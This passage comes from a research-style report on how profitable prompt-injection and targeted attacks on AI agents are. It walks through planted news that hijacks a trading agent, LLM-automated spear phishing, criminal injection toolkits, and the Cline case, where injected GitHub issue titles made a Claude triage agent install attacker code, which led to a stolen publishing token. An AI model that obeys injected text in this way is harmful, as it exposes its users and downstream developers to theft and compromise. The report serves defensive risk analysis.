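The truth is probably between these extremes. In Zscaler's payment test, the four models that paid came from only two developers, Meta and Google, which fits the idea that weaknesses cluster by model. One test site isn't enough to measure how strongly they cluster.

A shared model also helps the defender, since a vendor that spots a widespread instruction can retrain the model or filter the text for every user at once. Herley notes that scalable attacks are easy to see, because an attacker who reaches millions of people also reaches researchers and rivals. The thief could therefore earn less than the $40,000 if the vendor reacts before many agents have read the page.

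### The case of trading agents

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the clearest published numbers on how much extra money or effort it takes to reach one more victim. Wang and Saxena built a share-trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old by 2026. The agent received market data and news about 15 US companies and decided whether to buy, sell or hold each share. They then added short invented news items and counted how often the agent's decisions changed.

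Most of these items contained no instructions, so the study is mainly about planted news. The invented news changed the decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text written as instructions. Two items, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief who admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision in all ten attempts on all 15 shares.

Wang and Saxena estimate that a post costs less than one cent and that each extra victim costs nothing. In a backtest, which replays past market prices, each false item that pushed the agent to buy led it to place orders for about $16,000 of the $20,000 it had to spend. If 1,000 such agents read the same post and reacted in the same way, one attacker would cause $16 million of trades.

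The attacker would not receive that $16 million. To make money, they would have to trade ahead of the agents, which takes capital, a broker and fast execution, and the researchers assume an attacker who has none of these. For a better-equipped attacker, they estimate a profit of roughly $10 per agent, an order-of-magnitude figure that comes from a formula for how orders move prices, not from the backtest. The difficulty of making money therefore still limits the attack, even when reaching another victim is free.

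An attack can also succeed without the victim losing money. When the researchers repeatedly fed the agent false good news over two months, its account ended with $1,309 more on average than it would have without the attack, because share prices happened to rise. The attacker had still taken over the agent's decisions and exposed its owner to larger swings in value.

The study supports only part of the claim that agents will act together. When the researchers ran the agent 150 times without any false news, its decision never changed, so identical agents with identical input would probably do the same thing. Posts that worked best on GPT-4o-mini also changed the decisions of three other models in 46% to 72% of trials, when they appeared as ordinary headlines. But the researchers ran one agent at a time and did not simulate a crowd, and the same model reacted differently in different circumstances:

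- A fake panel of market indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held and 12% when it would have bought.
- Setting the agent to trade cautiously cut the average success rate from 70% in its aggressive mode to 28%.
- When several analyst agents reported to one that combined their views before the final trade, the rate fell from 75% to 9%.

People's agents will differ in these respects even if they share a model. Reusing a post also has limits. A post about one company, with the name unchanged, altered decisions about another company's shares only 7% of the time. An attacker can reach more agents that follow the same share without extra effort, but needs another post for agents that follow a different one.

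### What the agent can do for the thief

Many scams take little effort to start but much more once someone replies. Herley's example is the email from a supposed Nigerian official who needs help moving a fortune. Sending millions of these emails costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes hours of correspondence. He argues that scammers deliberately keep the story far-fetched so that sensible people ignore it and the scammers spend time only on people who are likely to pay.

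An AI agent can do some of that work, as Bing Chat did when it got the user to reveal their name in conversation. An agent with a payment card can find the checkout page, fill in the forms and pay. The thief's cost per victim, which Herley expected to stay high, could fall close to zero.

The thief can also leave the sorting to the agent by planting an instruction that applies only to agents able to pay. An agent that can't pay carries on with its task, and the thief loses nothing, whereas the Nigerian scammer wastes hours on a person who backs out. A low share of agents that can pay is therefore much less of an obstacle for the thief than for a human scammer, though the thief still needs enough of them to cover the fixed cost.

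The agent could also make a payment harder to dispute, because it acts from the user's account with the user's permission. Regulation E protects people against transfers they did not authorise, and a bank might argue that a user who let an agent pay had authorised the transfer. A hijacked agent could then do part of the mule's job. But the agent's provider keeps a record of what the agent read and did, which could help the user prove that someone else wrote the instruction.

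None of this protects the thief's receiving account. Florêncio and Herley considered a thief who steals $10 at a time, hoping nobody notices. To have an even chance of collecting $10,000, the thief needs each transfer to have less than a 0.07% chance of detection. The same calculation applies to 1,000 agents that each pay $10 to the same account, if a single complaint is enough for the bank to freeze it.

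### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley suggests that defenders can give low priority to attacks that are hard to turn into money or whose viable victims are rare and hard to recognise. He limits this advice to attacks by criminals who want money, and leaves open who is most at risk from other attackers.

Sellers also want money, but they avoid the monetisation problem. Suppose a hotel owner who plants a false review makes $40 profit on each $200 booking, and guests rarely cancel. That is 20% of each payment, twice the thief's share in the wide example, so the owner breaks even at 0.5% compliance. At 0.6%, the owner makes $200 and the thief loses $400. This may help explain why researchers find much more promotion than theft on the open web.

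A seller who gets agents to avoid a competitor's product gains from the competitor's lost sales, some of which may come to the seller. The seller doesn't need to receive a payment, so there is no transfer for a bank to reverse.

Stalkers already know whom they want to reach, so they don't have to choose a victim. A former partner may also know the victim's email address, habits and choice of assistant, which a stranger would have to research. If a stalker thinks reading the victim's messages is worth an evening's work, the value of the victim's bank account makes no difference.

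A state that wants one official's emails can afford to fail often. If each tailored message costs $500 and has a 10% chance of working, 29 messages would give it a 95% chance of at least one success for $14,500, a small sum for an intelligence agency. This assumes the attempts are independent and nobody notices the earlier ones.

Vandals can plant a destructive command in a few minutes and are satisfied if it works once. They aren't trying to steal money, so reversible payments and a shortage of money mules don't limit them.

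## Are AI tools making targeted attacks cheap enough to run on everyone?

The targeted attack in the worked example cost $500 because someone had to research each victim, write a message that fitted their work, and go through whatever came back. Language models can now do much of that work for a few cents. If the whole cost per victim fell that far, a thief could tailor attacks to thousands of ordinary people, which is known as automated targeting. Trials on human recipients show that the research and writing are already cheap, but turning the result into money is still hard. The public evidence of criminals preparing to attack AI agents consists mostly of advertisements.

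Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models could end the trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. It makes the same threat to everyone because working out what each victim would pay most to protect takes too much human time. A model could read each victim's files and choose the threat to suit. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because failing on one attempt in ten would reduce the attacker's income by only a tenth.

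### The break-even at $5 per victim

In the worked example, the thief had a 10% chance that the agent complied and a 50% chance of keeping the payment. If the cost per victim falls from $500 to $5, the break-even value is

V = $5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = $100

So the victim has to be worth only $100 instead of $10,000. The $5, like the $500, is an invented figure, and it covers the model's fees and a little of the thief's time.

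A lower cost also makes it easier to choose victims. Suppose, as before, that one person in 10,000 is a viable target and that a successful attack brings in $10,000.

| Cost per attempt | Break-even value of a victim | How much more common a sign must be among viable people | Cost per success if the thief picks people at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10,000 | 500 times | $5 million |
| $5 | $100 | 5 times | $50,000 |
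| $0.05 | $1 | No sign needed | $500 |

At $5 per attack, attacking people at random still loses money, but the thief can profit by using even a weak sign of who is worth attacking. For example, a job in an accounts department could easily be five times as common among people whose agents can pay invoices. At five cents, attacking everyone is profitable. The table understates the change because it keeps the share of people worth attacking fixed, when that share grows as the cost falls.

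### Research and writing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of automated spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities and randomly divided them into four groups. Their tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

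*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run as part of a university's phishing awareness training. The researchers started with only email addresses. For each address, their software read the top five search results, and language models running on their own computers wrote a profile and then an email.

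| Share of recipients who clicked the link | Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Czybik and colleagues (about 7,700 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | 3.9% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| The same, with a person checking | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by people for the recipients | 54% | 24.2% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI now matches human experts, but their trial only weakly supports this. Each group had about 25 people, so each rate above 50% represents 13 or 14 clicks. The participants had told the researchers their field of study and were expecting "targeted marketing emails". The human experts also wrote one message for their whole group, offering research posts to students of any subject, so the trial did not compare AI with a person tailoring each email. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear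 phishing* (2026), reports the same trial of 101 participants, not a second one.

When Czybik and colleagues made that comparison, people did more than twice as well as the models. They call this a conservative lower bound on the models' performance, because they used freely available models and did little to refine the instructions. A criminal with a stronger model might close some of the gap. More research on each victim might not help, because people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often.

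AI is still much cheaper. Czybik and colleagues put personalisation at about $0.03 per email, and Heiding and colleagues at about $0.04. Heiding's team also personalised emails by hand for four people, which took 34 minutes each. At the average Russian wage they use for low-cost labour ($5.47 an hour), that is about $3.10 per email. Using the click rates from the larger trial, a click costs about $0.30 with AI and $13 by hand.

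Both trials tested whether people click, and agents may react to personal detail quite differently. Radware's email to Deep Research worked partly because it fitted the user's request, which suggests that tailoring helps, but that was a single scenario built by researchers. Even for people, clicks are hard to measure ethically. For example, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate how suspicious emails looked instead of sending the emails to the people they were written for.

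Searching automatically for an injection that works now also takes little compute. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that one attempt takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time with its own tool and 2.9 to 14.5 seconds with three others.

### From clicks to profit

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They multiply the click rate by the chance that a click leads to a theft and by the average theft, for which they use an industry figure of $136. Nobody has a credible estimate of the middle term, so they borrow the rate at which visitors to legitimate shopping sites buy something, which has a median of 2.35%. For an email that AI researches and writes, the expected income is

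$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.72

Emailing one person takes $0.05 in fees and a minute of human time. At Russian wages this comes to $0.14, leaving a profit of $1.58 per person emailed. Building the tool takes about 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120, so a thief needs to email roughly 10,000 people to recover that cost.

The result depends heavily on the click rate. At the 10% that Czybik and colleagues measured, income falls to $0.32 per email, profit falls to $0.18, and the thief needs about 90,000 people. At the average US wage, the minute of human time alone costs $0.58, so every email loses money. Tailoring emails by hand would do even worse, bringing in $0.77 for half an hour's work at a 24.2% click rate.

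Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high.

### Sorting through stolen data

An attacker who steals a mailbox has to find the few valuable messages in it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A standard tool for spotting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its detections were false. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5% of its detections were false. The standard tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so a model was worth using only if each password would sell for more than about $0.40.

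The researchers also gave a model all of each employee's emails, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. The model correctly inferred that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. This wasn't stated in any single email, but the model pieced it together from grocery errands with one woman and secret meetings with another. A blackmailer could use this information, and no keyword search would have found it.

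Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, did this reliably. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per mailbox, well over the $5 in the example. Carlini and colleagues expect this cost to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

Language has protected some victims, and models weaken that protection too. When the researchers translated some of the emails, the standard tool found only 21 passwords in each of the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions. The model's count stayed within 6% across languages.

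Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attacks were not yet profitable. For instance, they spent $270 having a model search 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws. It found three serious ones, too few, they thought, to justify the cost. They also assume that the attacker already controls the victim's computer or has the data. An attacker who hijacks an assistant through a planted email may get only what the assistant gathered for one answer, which would leave much less to sort through.

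### Choosing targets on a budget

Attackers can also use a model to decide which victims are worth more effort. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied this for AI agents that break into servers. A honeypot is a decoy machine that defenders set up to waste attackers' time and record what they do. The agent had a fixed token budget for attacking 20 machines, of which 12 were real and 8 were honeypots.

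Before the agent attacks a machine, a detector probes it and gives it a score b between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks. The agent drops machines that look like decoys and ranks the others by

score = b × V − (1 − b) × 0.438 − μ × c

V is the severity of the machine's weakness on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.438 is the penalty for entering a decoy. c is the budget already spent on that machine, and μ rises when the agent is spending too fast. Before any spending, a machine with b = 0.9 and V = 0.8 scores 0.68. One with the worst possible weakness (V = 1) but b = 0.55 scores 0.35, so the agent tries the safer machine first. After entering a machine, the agent checks again and leaves if the machine seems to be a decoy.

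Xie and colleagues report that agents using this policy allocate their budget effectively. But the test conditions helped, because the second check relied on decoys blocking outgoing connections and real machines allowing them.

A thief choosing among AI assistants faces the same selection problem but would have much less information to put into such a formula. An attacker can learn about a server by probing it, but can usually learn nothing that way about an inbox.

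### What criminals are selling

*Notes from Underground*, by the security vendor Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. One tool writes the instruction as a meeting agenda, so that an assistant reads it when summarising the calendar. Sellers also plan to hide instructions in online adverts, which could reach agents on ordinary websites. Underhill's August 2026 article on criminals' injection tools reports Proofpoint's research, so the two are one piece of evidence.

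Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental". It doubts that assistants will read the hidden text in one of the PDF examples, because of where the seller's tool put it. It also thinks most criminals have little reason to switch to these methods while tricking people still works so well. It says most reports of these attacks come from researchers.

Proofpoint doesn't report how many buyers, victims or successful attacks there were, and an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell a tool. Proofpoint also doesn't describe any feature for researching recipients. The tools seem to make hidden instructions easier to produce, which helps with mass mailing at least as much as with automated targeting.

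*AI in the underground*, from the security vendor Sophos, reports more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with people who can put AI to criminal use. Several known recruiters were looking for prompt engineers, who specialize in writing instructions for models. This suggests that demand is growing and that many criminals lack the skill to use AI this way themselves.

### Money may still be hard to get out

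Even if research on targets is cheap, a gang can steal only as many payments as its money mules can move. Suppose they can move 100 payments a month. If 10% of agents comply, 1,000 attempts at $5 each will fill that capacity. Further attempts won't bring in more payments, but they will let the gang pick the largest 100. Cheaper attacks would then make the gang more selective, and people whose agents can pay only $100 would still be safe from it. A mule who keeps 10% would earn only $10 on such a payment.

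Carlini and colleagues ran into a similar obstacle when their model took control of a session on a real bank's website. It filled in a $500 transfer with 11 clicks and seven text entries, for about $3 in fees. But the bank requires a second confirmation before customers can pay a new recipient, so a real attack of this kind would have failed.

Blackmail may avoid the problem, because the victim sends the money and can pay in cryptocurrency. This makes the Enron result more worrying than a cheaper phishing email. The blackmailer still has to obtain compromising material and frighten the victim into paying, and Carlini and colleagues did not test how many people would pay.

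### Defenders can automate too

Heiding and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. If a filter caught the same share of the thief's messages, the $100 break-even value would rise to about $3,600.

But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that the filter rarely blocks genuine mail. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 18. The model also caught only 81% of ordinary phishing emails from public databases. Nobody had written the test emails to get past this filter, whereas a real attacker could test drafts against a similar one first.

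Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many extra defences it takes to offset a large number of attacks. If a target has n defences, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a target has ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about 0.1%. If each attack costs $5 instead of $500, the thief can launch 500 attacks for the same money. If all 500 are aimed at the same target, 16 such defences are enough to keep the chance below 0.1%.

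This is a mathematical model, not a measurement, and it assumes that the defences fail independently. But an assistant's caution and a filter built on the same model may fail against the same attacks. A bank's check on new recipients is less likely to share their weaknesses.

### Mass tailoring leaves traces

An attacker who emails one finance director gives one person the chance to notice. If the attacker instead tailors 10,000 messages and 10% of recipients comply, 9,000 attempts fail. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a report, there will be nine reports. Damianakis and Psounis likewise note that every failed attempt outside the laboratory is a chance to be caught.

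Heiding and colleagues warn that individually written emails will defeat filters that look for known text. But the emails will probably share other features, such as the account that receives the money, the server that collects the data or the domain that sends the mail. In Heiding's cost estimate, a domain can send about 100 emails before spam filters react, and a new one costs about $1, which adds only a cent per email. Bank accounts in other people's names are much harder to replace, so a thief who used a new one for every victim would again face a substantial cost per victim.

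Victims who received different messages may not realise that they were targeted by the same campaign, so someone still has to connect their reports. The company that runs their assistants is best placed to do this.

### What would show that the line is fading

Czybik and colleagues cite a study by the security vendor Barracuda in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was involved in 66% of data breaches. If automated targeting is spreading, that 0.1% share should rise sharply when measured the same way in the same mail stream. The count should include only messages with details that the sender must have looked up for that recipient, not just a name and employer copied from a leaked list.

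Cheaper targeting should also produce victims with smaller losses. At $500 per attempt, tailored attacks make sense only against people who can lose thousands of dollars. If investigators start finding victims who lost a few hundred dollars to messages that mentioned their real landlord or builder, the cost of targeting must have fallen. For AI agents, the clearest sign would be hidden instructions in many ordinary people's inboxes, each tailored to the recipient's affairs and all telling the agent to send money or data to the same place.

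Better-written spam, more forum advertisements, or more demonstrations by researchers would not show that targeted attacks have become cheap enough to run on everyone. If tailoring stays this cheap for several years and tailored attacks remain rare and aimed at large sums, the difficulty of getting money out is probably what protects ordinary people.

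## Which users carry most of the risk from targeted attacks?

As long as it is hard to get money out of ordinary people's accounts, most of the risk from targeted attacks falls on the few users whose agents can reach something worth an attacker's time, including some who own very little themselves. A user's risk depends on what the agent is allowed to do, how much the user's data or money is worth, and how easily a stranger can get the agent to read their text.

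### Privilege, value and exposure

A targeted attacker needs a way in, something to gain, and a target whose value is visible from outside. An agent that can pay any invoice but reads only records that colleagues type in gives a stranger no way in. An agent that reads every message to a public address but can only sort them into folders gives the attacker little to gain. Visible signs of value, such as a job title, matter because attackers who can't recognise a valuable target choose targets no better than chance.

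A targeted attack may harm someone other than the user, and the harm may not be financial. A journalist's list of sources has no market price, but a government may want it badly, and the sources could go to prison if it gets the list.

| User | What the agent may do | What that is worth | How a stranger reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual shopper | Search shops, perhaps pay by card | A few hundred dollars, which the bank may refund | Through reviews and product pages, but it is hard to reach one chosen shopper |
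| Software maintainer | Read bug reports, run commands, sometimes publish new versions | Access to everyone who installs the software | By filing a bug report, which anyone can do |
| Finance clerk | Read invoices, prepare or approve payments | Payments of thousands of dollars that look routine | By emailing an invoice |
| Executive's assistant | Read and send the executive's mail, manage the calendar | Confidential plans, and the authority of the executive's name | By emailing or sending an invitation |
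| Journalist | Read mail, search notes and files | Sources' names and unpublished stories | By sending a tip to a published address |

The entries are judgements about typical work, and people in the same job can face very different risks. A maintainer whose agent only labels bug reports is much safer than one whose agent runs commands.

The shopper's agent probably reads more text by strangers than the other agents do, but the shopper has the least to lose. The other four users have to deal with strangers as part of their jobs. A clerk who ignored emails from unknown suppliers would leave bills unpaid, and a journalist who ignored emails from strangers would miss stories.

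People who know about the danger may still grant agents access. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a journalist who has covered cybersecurity for years describes being wary of giving agents her files, browser and apps. A month after she started, her agents were sorting her email, filling out expense reports and booking hair appointments.

### How much access people have granted

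Menlo Ventures surveys consumers about their use of AI. Its 2026 report, quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given an agent access to email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 23% to health apps and 20% to financial accounts. TechRadar doesn't say whether these percentages cover all consumers or only those who use agents. If they cover only agent users, the shares of the whole population are much smaller. Menlo Ventures (2025) is a venture capital firm whose investments include Anthropic and the email security company Abnormal AI, and it profits if people adopt agents.

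A targeted attacker would most like to find an agent that can both read email and move money. Of those surveyed, 36% had connected their email and 20% had connected a financial account, but these figures don't show how many had connected both. The overlap would be 7% if the two kinds of access were unrelated (0.36 × 0.20), and 20% if everyone who connected a financial account had also connected their email.

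Access to an account also doesn't always include permission to spend from it. PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt*, based on 31,447 survey responses from US consumers between September 2025 and September 2026, reports that more people are connecting AI assistants to bank and card accounts. But the share interested in letting AI manage their money fell from 20% in September to November 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026. Among the heaviest users of AI, 41% wanted it to take a hands-on role.

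National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* says adoption appears concentrated among people with higher incomes, more education and white-collar jobs. If so, the people who give agents the most access also tend to have more to lose, and multiplying average access by average wealth will underestimate the risk.

### Ten incidents out of a thousand

A small group of users can carry most of the risk. Suppose an assistant has a million users. A thousand of them each have a 1% chance per year of being successfully targeted, and each would lose $100,000. The rest each have a 0.1% chance and would lose $100.

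| | High-value users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Loss per incident | $100,000 | $100 |
| Yearly chance of an incident | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected incidents per year | 10 | 999 |
| Expected loss per year | $1,000,000 | $99,900 |

The high-value users have 10 of the 1,009 expected incidents, or about 1%, and $1,000,000 of the $1,099,900 expected loss, or 91%.

Suppose attackers get better at reaching the high-value users, and those users' yearly chance of an incident doubles to 2%. The number of incidents rises only from 1,009 to 1,019, but the expected loss rises from $1.1 million to $2.1 million. A company that reports only the number of incidents would seem to have had a normal year.

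Investigating a sample of incidents may not help either. If investigators picked 100 of the 1,009 incidents at random, there would be about a 35% chance that none involved a high-value user. In that case, they could reasonably conclude that attacks on this assistant cost people about $100 each.

An average compliance rate has the same weakness. Suppose ordinary users' agents follow 0.5% of injected instructions, while high-value users' agents follow 10% because attackers tailor their messages to those users. The average over all users is 0.51%. If the rate for high-value users doubled to 20%, the average would rise only to 0.52%. A safety case would therefore need separate claims for different groups of users.

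The 91% depends on how much more high-value users stand to lose than other users. If each high-value user stood to lose $10,000 instead of $100,000, the group's share of the expected loss would fall to about 50%. Nobody has published real values for these figures, partly because there are so few confirmed victims.

### Who attackers have picked so far

The best evidence on who is likely to be attacked comes from older email attacks aimed at people. The researcher Martin Lee presented figures at the 2012 Virus Bulletin security conference for 11 million email addresses belonging to customers of a security company. In 2011, attackers sent 72,500 targeted emails to 28,300 of these addresses, or about one in 390.

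Large organisations had by far the highest risk. About 69% of customers with more than 5,000 users received at least one targeted email that year, compared with one in 89 customers with 250 users or fewer. Among the customers that received any, about 70% got no more than four, while four customers got over 1,000 each, which is more than 5% of all the emails.

In *Are You at Risk?* (2015), Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues at the security vendor Symantec looked for features that distinguish targeted organisations and employees from others. They used a case-control study, a method from medicine in which researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. They compared 3,183 organisations that had received at least one targeted email with 15,915 picked at random from those that had received only ordinary malicious email. They also compared 4,150 targeted employees with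 12,031 colleagues at 82 organisations, using information from LinkedIn profiles.

The result of such a study is an odds ratio, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with being a target:

OR = (targets with the feature × others without it) ÷ (others with the feature × targets without it)

For example, if 20 of 100 targeted employees and 5 of 100 other employees were assistants, the odds ratio would be (20 × 95) ÷ (5 × 80) = 4.75. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

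Researchers found higher risk in larger organisations and in sectors such as national security, energy and mining. Directors and senior executives were likely targets, but personal assistants were at even higher risk. Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) adds that the likelihood of being a target rose with the number of LinkedIn connections, up to 500. It warns that these are correlations, so deleting a LinkedIn account probably wouldn't make anyone safer.

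Thonnard and colleagues point out that a case-control study can't show how likely an attack is, because the researchers choose how many targets to include. Their study therefore can't provide a figure such as the 1% in the example. It also counts emails that the company's service caught and doesn't measure how much anyone lost. Attackers who want to hijack an agent may choose different targets, though an assistant with access to an executive's mailbox would attract them for the same reason.

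Newer data covers far more people but mostly measures mass attacks. Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (2020), examined 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails sent to Gmail users. Some users were at higher risk than others, although the campaigns looked indiscriminate at first. The risk varied with age, country, how often people used Gmail, and whether their details had appeared in an earlier data breach, according to CyberScoop's *42% of Gmail scams targeted American users, Google finds*.

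The 42% in CyberScoop's headline partly reflects how many Gmail users are American, so it doesn't show that individual Americans face a higher risk. In the 2015 study, people based in the US were less likely than others to be targets of tailored email.

### How strangers reached Cline's users

Software maintainers can be high-value targets, though they are rarely discussed as such, and an incident in February 2026 shows why they should be. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers had recently celebrated 5 million installs. In December 2025, the maintainers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it.

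In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan explains that the title of each report went straight into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could use a title to tell Claude to install a software package containing the attacker's code. Claude complied every time Khan tested this on a copy of the project.

The bug-sorting job had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache (files GitHub stores to save time) with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. When the nightly job loaded these, the attacker's code could copy the tokens (secret keys) that Cline used to publish its software.

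Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bug-sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers.

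That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimated 4,000 downloads, some possibly by automated systems. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at Endor Labs, a security vendor, who considers the overall impact low. The article also reports that the attacker and motive are unknown.

The attacker probably got the token by prompt injection, but this is not proven. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the bug-sorting job "the most obvious path". Rizwan describes how an attacker could have used that route but doesn't say that this one did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the same method. This attack appears to be the GitHub incident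 that Chen and colleagues cite, so their account is probably right but also unproven.

Anyone could file a bug report for free, and the agent that read the reports could run commands. The tokens gave access to a tool that many developers had set to update automatically, so the attacker did not need to know anything about the maintainers' finances. Khan notes that a malicious update would have run with each developer's full permissions, including access to their passwords and source code. The people who downloaded the altered version had done nothing unusual, and some may never have heard of the agent.

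### A stricter mode for people at higher risk

Some companies now offer stricter settings to users who face more danger. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional mode for "executives or security teams at prominent organizations" and said most users don't need it. At first, the mode was available only on plans for businesses, schools and healthcare providers. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts.

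Lockdown Mode limits or switches off:

- live web access, so that ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI already holds
- images in answers
- Deep Research, including shopping research
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites
- network access from Canvas, its tool for editing documents and code
- live connections to other services
- file downloads

Most of these features can let data out. ShadowLeak relied on Deep Research opening an attacker's web address, and EchoLeak, which affected a different product, hid stolen data in the address of an image. Turning a feature off is more reliable than training a model to recognise attacks, because an attacker can't make a model use a tool it doesn't have. However, OpenAI's announcement includes no test results.

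The mode protects less against hostile text that the model still reads. If a user asks for a summary of a document containing hidden instructions, those instructions could still make the summary falsely say that a supplier has changed its bank details. The user would then send the money to the attacker themselves, without any data leaving ChatGPT.

The mode also takes away much of what makes an agent useful. An executive's assistant who wants help with incoming mail, for example, needs a live connection to the mailbox. Business administrators can allow particular apps or actions within them, but each exception may reopen a route for attack that the mode had closed. A journalist with a personal account can turn the mode on before working on confidential notes, then turn it off to have an agent search the web. This is more practical than leaving it on all day, but the journalist has to remember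 to switch it.

For people who don't use the mode, OpenAI labels some features "Elevated Risk", such as internet access in its coding tool Codex. The label appears in the settings with an explanation of what could go wrong.

Lockdown Mode would not have protected Cline's users, because the agent involved was a different company's model running inside a software project. Cline responded by removing the agent, stopping its publishing jobs from sharing the cache, and replacing its long-lived tokens with a system that checks where each release comes from.

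### People who don't know they are targets

An optional mode protects only the people who choose it, and many likely targets have no reason to think they are targets. In the 2015 study, personal assistants were at higher risk than the executives they worked for, but OpenAI's announcement names executives and security teams. If a company gives the mode to its chief executive but not to the assistant who reads the same mailbox, an attacker can still reach the mailbox through the assistant, who is the easier target.

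In the invented example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 high-value users turn on such a mode and it prevents 90% of their losses. That saves $270,000 a year, about a quarter of the total expected loss. The other 700 high-value users are still exposed, and getting more ordinary users to turn it on would barely reduce the total.

The deployer could instead turn the mode on by default for users who seem to be at high risk. Suppose it picks 10,000 users, of whom 800 are high-value, and the inconvenience costs each selected user $50 a year. The mode would cost $500,000 and save about $720,000, even though more than nine in ten selected users didn't need it. Turning it on for all million users would cost $50 million and save less than $1 million.

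The deployer can identify high-risk users much more easily than an attacker can, because it can see which accounts are connected to an agent and how large the agent's payments are. Users may not like their assistant's provider making such judgements about them. Employers can do this more openly, because administrators can assign Lockdown Mode by role, but a freelance journalist or a volunteer maintainer has no administrator to do it for them.

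A harder problem is that a low-value user may be the way to a high-value one. Suppose each of the 1,000 high-value users trusts messages from five ordinary users, such as relatives or junior colleagues. Attackers go after these 5,000 people and hijack the agents of 0.5% of them in a year, which is 25 incidents. If each gives the attacker a 20% chance of reaching the $100,000, the expected loss is

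25 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $500,000

The incident records might show only 25 ordinary users who lost $100 each. In this version, nearly a third of the total expected loss comes through people who look unimportant.

This route also makes more work for the attacker, who has to find out who trusts whom and succeed twice instead of once. The attack can still fail if the final target checks the request, for instance if the finance clerk phones the supplier before changing any bank details, whoever the request seems to come from. Cline's users made no such check, because people who install an update expect it to be genuine. The project had to protect them where it published the software, and its maintainers may not have seen themselves as a target.

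## How does an outside attacker differ from a malicious user?

A malicious user has an account that the deployer can examine, restrict or close. An outside, or third-party, attacker reaches the agent through somebody else's account. Researchers tend to study the two separately. Chu's survey of attacks on agents, for example, leaves out people who misuse AI themselves. The most detailed published argument for how a developer could show that its protections are good enough is about malicious users, and several of its premises fail for outside attackers.

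### A safety case built around misbehaving users

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and must work for at least two weeks to have any chance of success. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to block those the model doesn't refuse. It also checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of new jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

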